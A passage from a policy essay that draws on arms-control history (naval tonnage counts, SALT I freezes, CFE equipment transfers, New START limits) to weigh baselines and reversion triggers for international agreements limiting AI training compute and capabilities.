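India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, less than two years after the US testing ban took effect. Their tests ended the ban, and the law had no provision for restoring it. The United States nevertheless conducted no nuclear explosions over the next 27 years. It had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, although the Senate refused to approve it, and it had little need for tests that would have encouraged other countries to resume theirs. A legal release is therefore weak evidence that a state will abandon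 a restraint it still prefers.

The word "test", which had seemed clear enough in 1992, was used in different senses in late 2025. At the end of October, President Donald Trump announced that because of other countries' testing programmes, the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and its government replied that these were not nuclear tests. Trump then claimed Russia and China were secretly testing underground. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned American tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In November, President Vladimir Putin told Russian officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for nuclear tests.

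In these statements, "test" referred to at least three activities. The first is flying a missile without setting off a warhead. The second is an experiment on nuclear material that produces no self-sustaining chain reaction, which the major nuclear powers regard as compatible with the test ban. The third is a nuclear explosion, which can be too small for distant monitoring stations to detect reliably. For years, the United States has accused Russia of conducting experiments with a small nuclear yield, which Russia denies.

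This ambiguity is dangerous because the promises are reciprocal. Russia had said in 2023 that it would test if the United States did, and the United States was now promising to match Russia. If either government mistook a permitted experiment for a nuclear explosion and responded by setting off a real one, that would meet the other's condition for testing.

Russia made a narrower conditional promise about missiles. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States left it in August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Putin then promised that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the banned missile.

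On 4 August 2025, Russia's foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its missile moratorium. It cited American launchers in the Philippines, an exercise in Australia and plans to station missiles in Germany. Whether a launcher that arrives for an exercise counts as deployed is debatable, though the one in the Philippines had stayed for more than a year. The withdrawal was also broader than the original promise, which would have allowed Russia to respond region by region. Russia had written the condition, judged that it had been met and chosen the response, and no other state could formally object. Russia had also fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in November 2024, before ending the moratorium.

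### Extraordinary events

Many arms treaties let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The clause does not list these events. Under the NPT, a state must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council and describe the events. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, required six months' notice. Other parties can use the notice period to negotiate, but the clause does not let them block the withdrawal.

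North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day of the three-month notice period remained. Finke records that it cited hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution as its reasons. Many states do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

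The notice period worked reasonably well in 1993 because it gave the United States and North Korea a deadline for talks. North Korea then avoided a second notice period by treating its suspended notice as having one day left to run. Drafters can prevent this by requiring any renewed notice to run for the full period. It is harder to prevent a state from breaking a treaty and then leaving before it faces the consequences. A treaty could stop withdrawal from taking effect during an investigation, but a state determined to leave could ignore that too.

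The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and left the following June. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty hindered the development of defences against missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union, the original rival, no longer existed. These changes took place over a decade or more, so they are hard to describe as events, but Russia did not contest the right to withdraw. It called the decision a mistake. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a separate treaty on nuclear warheads that had never entered into force.

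The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, restricts the timing of withdrawal more tightly. A state must give twelve months' notice and stays bound for as long as it is party to an armed conflict. By contrast, the second London naval treaty let a party suspend its obligations if it was at war and considered its naval needs materially affected. A rule that keeps states bound during a war offers more protection, but states that expect to need the weapons are unlikely to accept it.

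### Speed, ambiguity and abuse

The table compares the triggers by the event, the right to declare it and the delay before it has its effect.

| Trigger | Event | Who declares it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran snapback | "Significant non-performance" | Any state in the deal | 30 days |
| 1930 escalator clause | Outsider's building affects a party's security | The affected party | None |
| 1936 gun limit | No agreement from the other naval powers | Nobody | Fixed date |
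| 1936 escalator clause | Outsider authorises, builds or acquires an oversized ship | Any party | Three months |
| 1992 US test law | Foreign nuclear test | Nobody | None |
| Russian missile moratorium | American missiles in a region | Russia | None |
| NPT withdrawal | "Extraordinary events" | The departing state | Three months |
| ABM withdrawal | "Extraordinary events" | The departing state | Six months |

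The formal delay is often the shortest part of the process. More than six years passed between the IAEA's first finding that Iran was over the limits and the return of the sanctions, and the snapback took only the last 30 days. The parties to the 1936 treaty took about five months to go from questioning Japan to setting the new limit. That delay was tolerable when a battleship took several years to build. A developer can finish a large AI training run in a few months, so the same procedure might not end until after the rival's model was ready.

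A precise trigger can still be hard to apply. "A ship of more than 35,000 tons" is far clearer than "extraordinary events", yet the parties to the 1936 treaty struggled to apply it because they could not inspect the ship. States could invoke the vaguer clauses quickly because they did not have to prove anything, but other states then disagreed over whether to recognise North Korea's withdrawal or enforce the sanctions on Iran. The trigger for the gun limit avoided both problems because the parties could easily tell whether Japan had signed. AI agreements could use similar tests, such as whether a named country has joined by a given date or has admitted inspectors, though the results would be weak evidence of how dangerous that country's models are.

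None of these agreements gave an independent body the power to declare the trigger met. The IAEA reported on Iran's conduct, but its findings neither started nor stopped the snapback. States probably prefer to keep this power because an independent body could mistakenly oblige them to stay in a treaty that endangers them, or release a rival from one that protects them. But this also lets a party cite an event that has little to do with its real motive. Finke rates withdrawal for extraordinary events high on preserving sovereignty but low on accuracy and verifiability. Finke would omit such a clause from an AI agreement if no one outside the agreement could realistically build frontier models.

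Leaving out the clause would make abuse harder, but it could also keep cautious states from signing. The 1936 treaty offers a better compromise because its vaguest trigger permits the smallest departure from the agreement. Under a similar AI agreement, Alder could change the schedule of its permitted training runs whenever it thought circumstances required it. To exceed the compute cap, it would need evidence that Cedar had done so, and it would have to specify how much more compute it wanted. The parties would then have a short, fixed time to agree on a higher cap before Alder could exceed the old one alone.

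## How arms-control agreements have fixed baselines

Once a trigger is met, the parties need to know which level to return to or measure from. Arms-control negotiators rarely had an earlier limit to copy. They counted what each side already owned, froze construction on a chosen date or, more recently, offered to keep the limits of a treaty that was about to expire. Each state had reasons to dispute the count, and some changed what would be counted before negotiations ended.

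### Counting unfinished battleships

In 1921, Japan and the United States were building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Britain had authorised four more, and no treaty limited how many a navy could have. The American government invited Britain, Japan, France and Italy to a conference in Washington. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened it on 12 November with a speech printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). He proposed that the naval powers abandon their building programmes, scrap some older ships and build no more capital ships for at least ten years. The size of each navy would depend on its "existing naval strength", measured in tons of capital ships.

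Japan wanted slightly more than 60 per cent of the tonnage of the larger navies because of its geographical position. In a U.S. Department of State telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes objected that setting ratios by "general assumptions of national needs" would bring back competitive building. His objection had merit, since existing ships can be counted, while any navy can find reasons to need more.

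Many of the ships were unfinished, however. Hughes's experts counted the work already done, so a half-built 40,000-ton ship added 20,000 tons to its owner's strength. This rule favoured the United States, which had a very large building programme. It offered to scrap 15 new capital ships that would have totalled 618,000 tons when complete, according to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*. Hughes told his ambassador that by this count Japan's strength was nearer 50 than 60 per cent of America's, and that an offer of 60 was therefore generous. Japan's share would probably have been higher if the experts had counted only finished ships.

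Planned ships raised a different problem. Hughes called for scrapping 66 ships, and Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) notes that these included four large British ships whose construction had not begun. Britain had already spent money on them and had to give them up, even though they would have added almost nothing to its existing strength under the American rule.

The worst quarrel was over the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes wanted to scrap as unfinished. According to the naval-history blog Naval Gazing (2018), the Japanese delegates replied that the ship had entered service a few weeks before the conference and that schoolchildren had helped to pay for it. How complete the ship was hardly affected the ratio, because a ship that was 98 per cent complete would count for 98 per cent of its tonnage. This partial credit helped the experts add up the totals,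 but the delegates still had to decide whether to keep or scrap each ship.

They settled the matter in mid-December by agreeing that Japan would keep the *Mutsu* and scrap the older *Settsu*, which left it with two battleships of the latest design. Hughes said the ships differed little in tonnage but considerably in efficiency, according to the newspaper report *Smaller Navies* (1921). The United States would therefore finish two more modern ships and Britain would build two, and both would scrap older ships in exchange. The table gives the tonnages from the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

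| | Kept at the start | Modern ships added later | Older ships scrapped in exchange | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | Two, 65,200 | Two, 40,000 | 525,850 |
| British Empire | 580,450 | Two, up to 70,000 | Four, 91,500 | 558,950 |
| Japan | 301,320, including *Mutsu* at 33,800 | None | None | 301,320 |

The naval-history site Navy General Board points out that the quarrel over one ship added five modern battleships, about 169,000 tons in all, to Hughes's plan. Total tonnage hardly rose, because the navies gave up older ships in return. But a tonnage limit counts a ton of old ship the same as a ton of new ship, so the three navies could become more powerful while staying close to the agreed figures.

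The 5:5:3 ratio comes from the treaty's caps on replacement ships, which were 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire and 315,000 for Japan. The ships the navies initially kept were in a ratio of about 5:5.8:3, and the navies would reach the caps only as they replaced old ships over the following decades. The delegates based the ratio on existing strength, then rounded it and applied it to future fleets.

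They also had to define a ton. New ships were measured in tons of 2,240 pounds, when ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Finished ships kept the ratings their own navies had given them. The starting totals therefore mixed several methods of measurement, but the parties avoided another dispute over each listed ship.

The powers had hardly any aircraft carriers to count. The treaty classed all carriers built or under construction on 12 November 1921 as experimental and allowed 135,000 tons each to the United States and the British Empire and 81,000 to Japan. The delegates had applied the same 5:3 ratio they used for battleships to a weapon whose value nobody yet knew. When a technology is too new for a meaningful count, a ratio borrowed from an older one may be the best negotiators can do, although it has no particular connection with the danger.

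For naval bases in much of the Pacific, the three powers agreed to keep the status quo as it stood on the day of signing, 6 February 1922. The text lists no guns or dry docks. This saved time, but a government that suspected a breach would have had to show what had been on a particular island on that day.

The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923. Navies then had six months to make the surplus ships unfit for war and 18 months to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets. The treaty would run until at least 31 December 1936, and any party could end it for everyone with two years' notice. Japan, whose navy had come to resent the ratio, gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended on the earliest date it allowed. A baseline of existing strength is relatively easy to agree on because nobody has to justify what they already own. But it also keeps the weaker party in that position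 for as long as the agreement lasts.

### A freeze on a date

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the interim agreement of SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The agreement set baselines by date rather than by ratio. Each country promised not to start building additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. For submarine missiles, the baseline was the number of launchers operational or under construction on 26 May, the day of signing.

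The agreement gave no number for the land-based launchers. The United States had 1,054 and estimated that the Soviet Union had 1,618, including those under construction, but the Soviet government supplied no figure. The freeze could work without an agreed number because it prohibited starting construction of new launchers, and satellites could photograph new excavations. In 1973, the United States noticed unfamiliar silos at Soviet missile sites. The Soviet government said they were for controlling launches, and the United States eventually accepted this.

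Submarines were harder to count because a shipyard can build sections indoors long before anyone sees a hull. Soviet negotiators claimed more submarines under construction than American intelligence had found. The two governments settled on a starting figure of 740 launchers for the Soviet Union and 656 for the United States. The Soviet Union could go up to 950, but beyond 740 it had to dismantle an old launcher for each new one. A generous count of unfinished submarines therefore let it build more before dismantling anything.

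By early 1976, the Soviet Union had fallen behind in dismantling the old launchers. It acknowledged the delay when the Americans raised it and caught up within months. The delay would have been much harder to prove if the two sides had kept arguing over what "under construction" meant instead of agreeing on a number.

A more serious weakness was that the freeze applied to launchers but not warheads, so both countries enlarged their arsenals within the limits by fitting more warheads to each missile. Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025) observe in *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* that early agreements like SALT I mainly capped the growth of missiles and other delivery vehicles, with little or no verification. Later treaties also limited deployed warheads.

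### Troops in Central Europe

A freeze avoids some arguments about numbers because each party only has to stop where it is. If the parties must reduce to an equal level, the starting count determines how much each gives up. That count was a major obstacle in the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks, which NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact held in Vienna from 1973 to 1989.

NATO wanted to limit each alliance to 700,000 ground troops in Central Europe. It had about 790,000 there. In 1976, the Warsaw Pact said it had 805,000, while Western governments estimated that it had about 960,000.

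The Warsaw Pact would have had to withdraw about 105,000 soldiers by its own count, not many more than NATO's 90,000, but 260,000 by the Western estimate. If NATO had accepted the Pact's count and the Western estimate was right, the Pact could have withdrawn the promised 105,000 and still had 855,000 soldiers in the area, about 155,000 above the ceiling.

Some of the gap may have come from differing definitions rather than deception. Armies differ in whether soldiers or civilians build roads, run railways and work in depots, so two honest counts could disagree. Soviet secrecy made it difficult to find out how much of the gap definitions explained. The Warsaw Pact accepted the principle of a common ceiling in 1978, so the two alliances more or less agreed on the final level while still disagreeing about their current numbers.

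In December 1985, the Western states proposed starting reductions without an agreed troop count. The United States would withdraw 5,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 11,500. Both alliances would then stop increasing their forces for three years while inspectors visited up to 30 times a year. This was sensible, because inspections could have produced the troop counts that the two sides had failed to agree on in twelve years. But the Soviet side objected to the inspections, and the talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

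### Equipment moved before the count

The talks that replaced MBFR were much more successful. They dealt first with equipment, which is easier to define and count than soldiers. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed on 19 November 1990, limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles and aircraft between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each party had to declare what it had there and destroy or convert any excess.

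Before the signing, the Soviet Union legally moved roughly 57,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply, so it no longer had to destroy them under the treaty. It probably had several motives, since it was already withdrawing from Eastern Europe and replacing older equipment elsewhere. By comparison, the treaty led its members to eliminate a verified total of over 50,000 pieces of heavy equipment, according to Fella and colleagues.

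The Soviet government also reassigned some army units to the navy and argued that their equipment was exempt. The other parties rejected this and delayed ratification. In a June 1991 settlement, the Soviet Union agreed in a legally binding statement to offset the naval units' equipment with reductions elsewhere. In a separate political pledge, it promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals by the end of 1995.

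Those 14,500 pieces were about a quarter of what the Soviet Union had moved, so the settlement recovered only part of the lost reductions. The other parties had some leverage because they hadn't yet ratified the treaty, but they would have had much less once it was in force. Russia inherited the pledge and had not finished the work by the deadline.

The drafters could have reduced the problem by taking an earlier date as the baseline. If the treaty had covered everything west of the Urals when the talks opened in March 1989, moving a tank the following year would not have exempted it. But a state that has already moved its equipment may refuse to sign on those terms. The parties would also need reliable records from before anyone had a duty to keep them.

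### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea's case was different because inspectors suspected that its declaration left out material. In May 1992, North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material, which included about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a weapon. North Korea said it had separated this plutonium from damaged reactor fuel on one occasion in 1990.

The inspectors took samples and dated them by measuring americium, a metal that one form of plutonium decays into. Separating plutonium chemically removes the americium that has already built up, so the amount present later indicates how long ago the separation took place. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The declared 90 grams could be genuine, but there was probably more plutonium that the inspectors hadn't seen.

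In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste that could help establish how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea refused, and in March it gave its first notice of withdrawal from the NPT. In 1994, it removed the fuel from its main reactor in a way that made it much harder to reconstruct the reactor's history.

Under the agreement that the United States and North Korea reached that October, North Korea froze the reactor and its plutonium plant immediately, but did not have to account for its past production until it was due to receive the key parts of two new reactors. The agreement broke down in 2002 and 2003, before that point. The freeze stopped known plutonium production for eight years, which seems well worth having, but the delay in accounting left the United States uncertain whether North Korea already had enough plutonium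 for a bomb or two.

### Keeping the limits of an expired treaty

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. When the treaty was about to expire, these limits were a baseline the two countries had already negotiated, much as the Security Council had old resolutions to restore against Iran.

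In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the treaty's main numerical limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include the treaty's monitoring measures. President Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but as of December the United States had not formally replied, according to Fella and colleagues.

The treaty expired in February 2026. Trump declined to extend it and called for a new and better agreement. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said later that month that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Russia therefore needs some way to tell whether the United States has exceeded the limits, and the United States needs some way to tell whether Russia has.

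Monitoring had broken down well before the expiry. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States then withheld its own verification measures. Fella and colleagues also describe a legal dispute over Russia's suspension. The United States called it a violation because the treaty did not provide for suspension, while Russia relied on the Vienna Convention's general rules. At the end of 2025, both countries were still understood to be keeping to the treaty's numerical limits.

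In the last counts that both countries published, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the New START limit, and the United States reported 1,420. These figures depend on the treaty's counting rules, which count each bomber as one warhead although it can carry many more. An informal promise to keep "the limits" works only if both sides continue to use such rules.

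The reductions are also fairly easy to reverse. The United States met its launcher limit partly by disabling four missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic-missile submarines, and it can reopen them. Both countries can put more warheads on missiles they already have. Inspectors were especially useful for checking warhead numbers, because satellites can detect a new submarine or silo but not how many warheads are inside a missile.

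Taking a baseline from an old treaty saves time because the parties don't have to invent a number or definitions. But the number becomes outdated without declarations and inspections. The treaty may also leave out later developments, which in this case included China's growing arsenal and new types of weapon.

### Baselines in the argument over AI and nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for ideas about governing AI. Some concern the physicists who tried to keep fission research secret in the 1930s, while others concern treaties, deterrence or the safety of power stations.

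There are substantial arguments against comparing AI to nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon is a specific military device, but AI has uses throughout the economy. Much of it is software, private companies build most of it, and it changes quickly. Governments also don't agree about its dangers the way they agreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, adds that many AI technologies are relatively easy to copy once someone has invented them.

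A baseline for AI would be harder to fix than one for conventional or nuclear arms. The MBFR negotiators couldn't agree on who counted as a soldier, and AI negotiators would have similar trouble classifying chips, because the same chip can train a frontier model one week and answer customer complaints the next. A developer could also hide a copy of a model's weights on a few drives, whereas satellites could still find Soviet tanks beyond the Urals. The American government knew how many missiles it owned, but it might have to ask private companies which models they had trained. If talks on AI took 15 years, as the talks on troops in Vienna did, the systems under discussion would no longer be in use.

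Hatz replies that comparing two quite different technologies can still help by supplying concepts, identifying approaches that won't work and making ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This defends the cases here well, because the disputes over *Mutsu* and the Warsaw Pact's troops had little to do with how the weapons worked. Anyone who must give things up according to a count has a reason to influence it, whatever is being counted. The lesson is still modest, because several works in the review caution that history offers few cases and no way to rerun them. Nobody can check, for example, whether Japan would have signed if it had had to give up *Mutsu*.

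Developers could easily game an AI freeze if they knew its terms far in advance. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, announce in June that each company's largest training run completed by December will become its permanent limit. Alder's largest run so far used 3 × 10^25 operations. Alder now has a reason to rush to complete a run of 9 × 10^25 by December, even if it has no commercial use for the model, because that would triple its permanent limit. Birch has the same incentive, so the announcement could cause the race that the companies wanted to prevent.

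A limit based on runs completed before the announcement would remove this incentive. Hughes did something similar by presenting his plan on the first day of the conference, before the other governments could adapt their shipyards to it. Alder might still claim that a half-finished run should count, so the companies would need a rule for unfinished work. Counting the run in proportion to the operations already performed would be simple, but as with *Mutsu*, they would still have to decide whether Alder may finish the model.

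Alder could also do what the Soviet Union did and move its chips to a country outside the agreement before the first declaration. Alder would gain less from this if it had to declare all chips owned since an earlier date, wherever they are now. Such an obligation would work better for chips than for models. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying past nuclear treaties if it focuses on hardware. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, are more cautious about the parallel with uranium, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect, and because releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent.

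For models, the closer precedent is North Korea's declaration. An inspector who examines every model on Alder's list learns nothing about a model that Alder left off it. The inspectors in North Korea were lucky that plutonium carries a chemical record of its age, but a copied file may have no comparable record. It may therefore be wiser to begin as the 1994 agreement did, by stopping new production that the parties can observe and leaving the full inventory for later. The parties should then expect some uncertainty about what already exists and avoid a reversion clause that depends on knowing it exactly.

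Fairness is likely to be as much of an obstacle as measurement. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it believed the plan would preserve American dominance. A freeze on AI at existing strength would invite the same objection. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and on that assumption China would be accepting second place. Japan accepted an inferior position in 1922, but only after it had kept *Mutsu* and secured the limit on Pacific bases. China would probably want something comparable, such as access to chips or a higher limit for the side that is behind.

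McNamara suggests that one power could begin without settling any of this, by taking a small step by itself and continuing to encourage others to follow. Political scientists call this graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. The United States and Russia did something like it in 1991 and 1992, when they pledged to withdraw many short-range nuclear weapons without negotiating a treaty or an equal total. Alder could similarly shut down one cluster of chips and invite Birch to shut down another. Neither would need to know how many chips the other had in total, but they would need to know that to agree on equal limits, or to tell whether the other had shut down a large part of its capacity or only a few spare machines.

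## What AI developers and states could revert to without earlier limits

AI developers have no earlier common limit to restore, whereas arms-control negotiators could count ships or reuse the numbers in an old treaty. Alder and Birch would therefore have to build a baseline from the models they own, the computing they use or the speed at which they have been advancing. The six main candidates are a freeze at today's frontier, a cap on training compute, an earlier rate of progress, a fixed gap between leader and follower, a minimum breakout time, and the last model that someone judged safe. Depending on which baseline they choose, the same company might have to delete its best model or could carry on almost as before.

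### A freeze at today's frontier

A freeze prohibits models more capable than those that exist on a chosen date. The parties can apply it to each company separately, holding each at its own level, or set a common ceiling at the level of the best model and let the others catch up. If Birch is seven months behind Alder, a company-by-company freeze would keep it there, and Birch would probably resent this as Japan resented its naval ratio. Birch would find a common ceiling easier to accept, but Alder would lose its lead, and several companies would end up with models as capable as the one that caused the alarm. A thief could then steal such a model by breaking into whichever company had the weakest security.

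Either version needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. To calculate its log-perplexity, a tester takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test file, and averages the negative logarithms:

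L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, where lower scores are better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose only from about 37 to 40 per cent. Small differences can still matter a lot. OpenAI reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open problems. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

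Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes a proposal for the industry to agree on a first limit and on what developers must achieve before they go beyond it. If the limit were today's best score, it would work as a freeze, with the same ceiling for every developer.

According to the newspaper, scores are also hard to compare between companies, partly because their models divide text into different tokens. Suppose Alder's model divides a test file into 1,000 tokens and averages 0.80, while Birch's divides it into 800 and averages 0.95. Birch's average looks worse, but its total for the file is 760 against Alder's 800, so it predicts the file better. Dividing each total by the number of characters in the file would correct for this, but not for differences in training data, since a model trained on more code will do better on a file of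 code whether or not it is more capable in general.

Perplexity also doesn't measure much of the improvement that comes from later training. Developers train a finished base model further in reasoning and tool use, which can make it far more capable without improving the base model's score. A freeze on perplexity alone would therefore let Alder keep improving the models it already has.

As with the *Mutsu*, the parties must also decide whether the baseline includes unreleased models. If it doesn't, Alder may have to shelve a model it has already paid for.

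### A fixed cap on training compute

A compute cap limits the number of operations in a training run, regardless of what the model can do. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, give 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. They prefer compute to capability tests as the main threshold, partly because tests cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

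A cap on training compute can be lower than the amount developers have already used to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest a cap of 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what they estimate the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Developers could keep existing models that exceeded the cap but could not train them again.

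A cap's main weakness, as Finke points out, is that models trained within the cap keep improving as algorithms and data get better. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a training run of C operations after t years achieves what would have taken C × gᵗ operations at the start. The table applies this formula to a cap of 10^25 operations, with two assumed rates of improvement.

| Years after the cap begins | Equivalent at 3× a year | Equivalent at 6× a year |
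|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 |

Alder's largest training run before it signed the agreement used 3 × 10^25 operations. Alder could match the model from that run within the cap after one year at the slower rate, or after about seven months at the faster rate. After that, it could legally train models better than any it had before the agreement, so the cap would delay Alder rather than hold it at an earlier level.

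A cap would probably lower these rates. Researchers find many improvements by running large experiments, and some methods help only in very large runs. If efficiency improved by only 1.5 times a year, a training run at the cap after two years would match a run of 2.25 × 10^25 at the start, which is much less alarming. Restrictions on research, which Scher and colleagues also propose, could slow progress further. But nobody can know the actual rate until a cap is in force.

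The cap could be lowered as efficiency improves. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise it, using broad capability tests to detect when developers reach a given level of performance with less computing. They note that the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without full parliamentary approval. If the panel met once a year, efficiency gains would still loosen the cap by a factor of three or six between meetings, so the panel would have to set each new cap low enough to allow for the coming year's gains.

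A cap also becomes harder to police as it falls. To hold the effective level constant for two years at the faster rate, the parties would have to lower a cap of 10^25 operations to about 2.8 × 10^23. Ten thousand chips of the kind in the earlier example need 29 days for a run of 10^25 operations, but about 280 of them could do the smaller run in the same time and would be much easier to hide.

An equal cap favours companies with efficient methods over those with more chips. It also gives companies a reason to undercount their computing. Alder could split one large run into several that each stay under the cap, or have an older, larger model write training data for a new one and not count the computing used to write it. The cap should therefore cover all the computing that contributes to a model, including computing used on its predecessors.

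### An earlier rate of progress

A rate baseline limits how fast capabilities grow without stopping their growth. No developer has promised to return to an earlier year's pace, but some already use such a pace to define a danger sign.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds for self-improvement that refer to 2024. A model would reach the High threshold if its impact were "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against the researchers' "2024 baseline". OpenAI would then have to meet a stricter security standard.

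A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. The sign would be either a superhuman research agent or a model "causing a generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", "sustainably for several months". OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is lower, a sustained twofold acceleration. OpenAI's wording may soon change. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

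OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of a fifth of the time a model generation took in 2024, which implies a baseline of about 20 weeks. Its example of a generation is the step between its reasoning models o1 and o3. It previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version in December, then announced o3 later that month and released it in April 2025. The step took 14 weeks from preview to announcement, 19 from full release to full release, or 31 from preview to full release. A fifth of the step could therefore be about three to six weeks, depending on which dates are used.

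The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* raises a similar objection, arguing that OpenAI cannot measure the threshold because it has not defined a generational improvement, a way to compare releases, or "several months". It proposes a halt when an independent body judges that models have reached a 50 per cent time horizon of two months. This would remove the need for a reference year, but testers would need many tasks that take skilled people two months each, which would be slow and expensive to prepare.

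Data on loss (here meaning log-perplexity) offer a more systematic way to estimate the reference rate. OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

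The two rates differ enough to make a reversion worthwhile. A developer whose best model scores 0.76 would reach 0.70, where Pachocki expects new abilities to begin, in less than five months at the 2026 rate and in about 2.7 years at the earlier rate.

The reference rate depends on which years the parties choose. The score fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in at most 15 months, but at 0.022 a year that fall would have taken more than three and a half years. A company could propose the period around GPT-4's release to get a generous baseline, or the slower years that followed to get a strict one. The 2026 line also covers only a few months and one company's models.

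If loss were the agreed measure, OpenAI would already have exceeded a fivefold acceleration. That alone wouldn't meet the Critical threshold, which requires an AI model to have caused the acceleration. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes its faster progress mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. This is plausible, but OpenAI has an interest in saying so, because it would have to halt development if automation were the main cause.

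Outsiders would struggle to check whether OpenAI had reached its threshold of a fivefold acceleration in research, because speeding up one part of research speeds up the whole by much less. If coding takes up 60 per cent of the work and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job gets only about 2.2 times faster, because the other 40 per cent takes as long as before. AI would have to make 80 per cent of the work instantaneous to produce a fivefold acceleration. OpenAI could therefore be far below its threshold even if programmers reported a tenfold gain in a survey.

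The causes also interact. Suppose Alder would progress 1.5 times as fast with more chips alone and 1.2 times as fast with AI assistants alone. With both, it might progress three times as fast rather than 1.8 times (1.5 × 1.2), because the assistants use the new chips to run experiments that nobody previously had time for. There is no obvious way to divide this extra gain between the chips and the AI. Alder could learn more by withholding the assistants from some of its teams for several months, but few companies would do this during a race.

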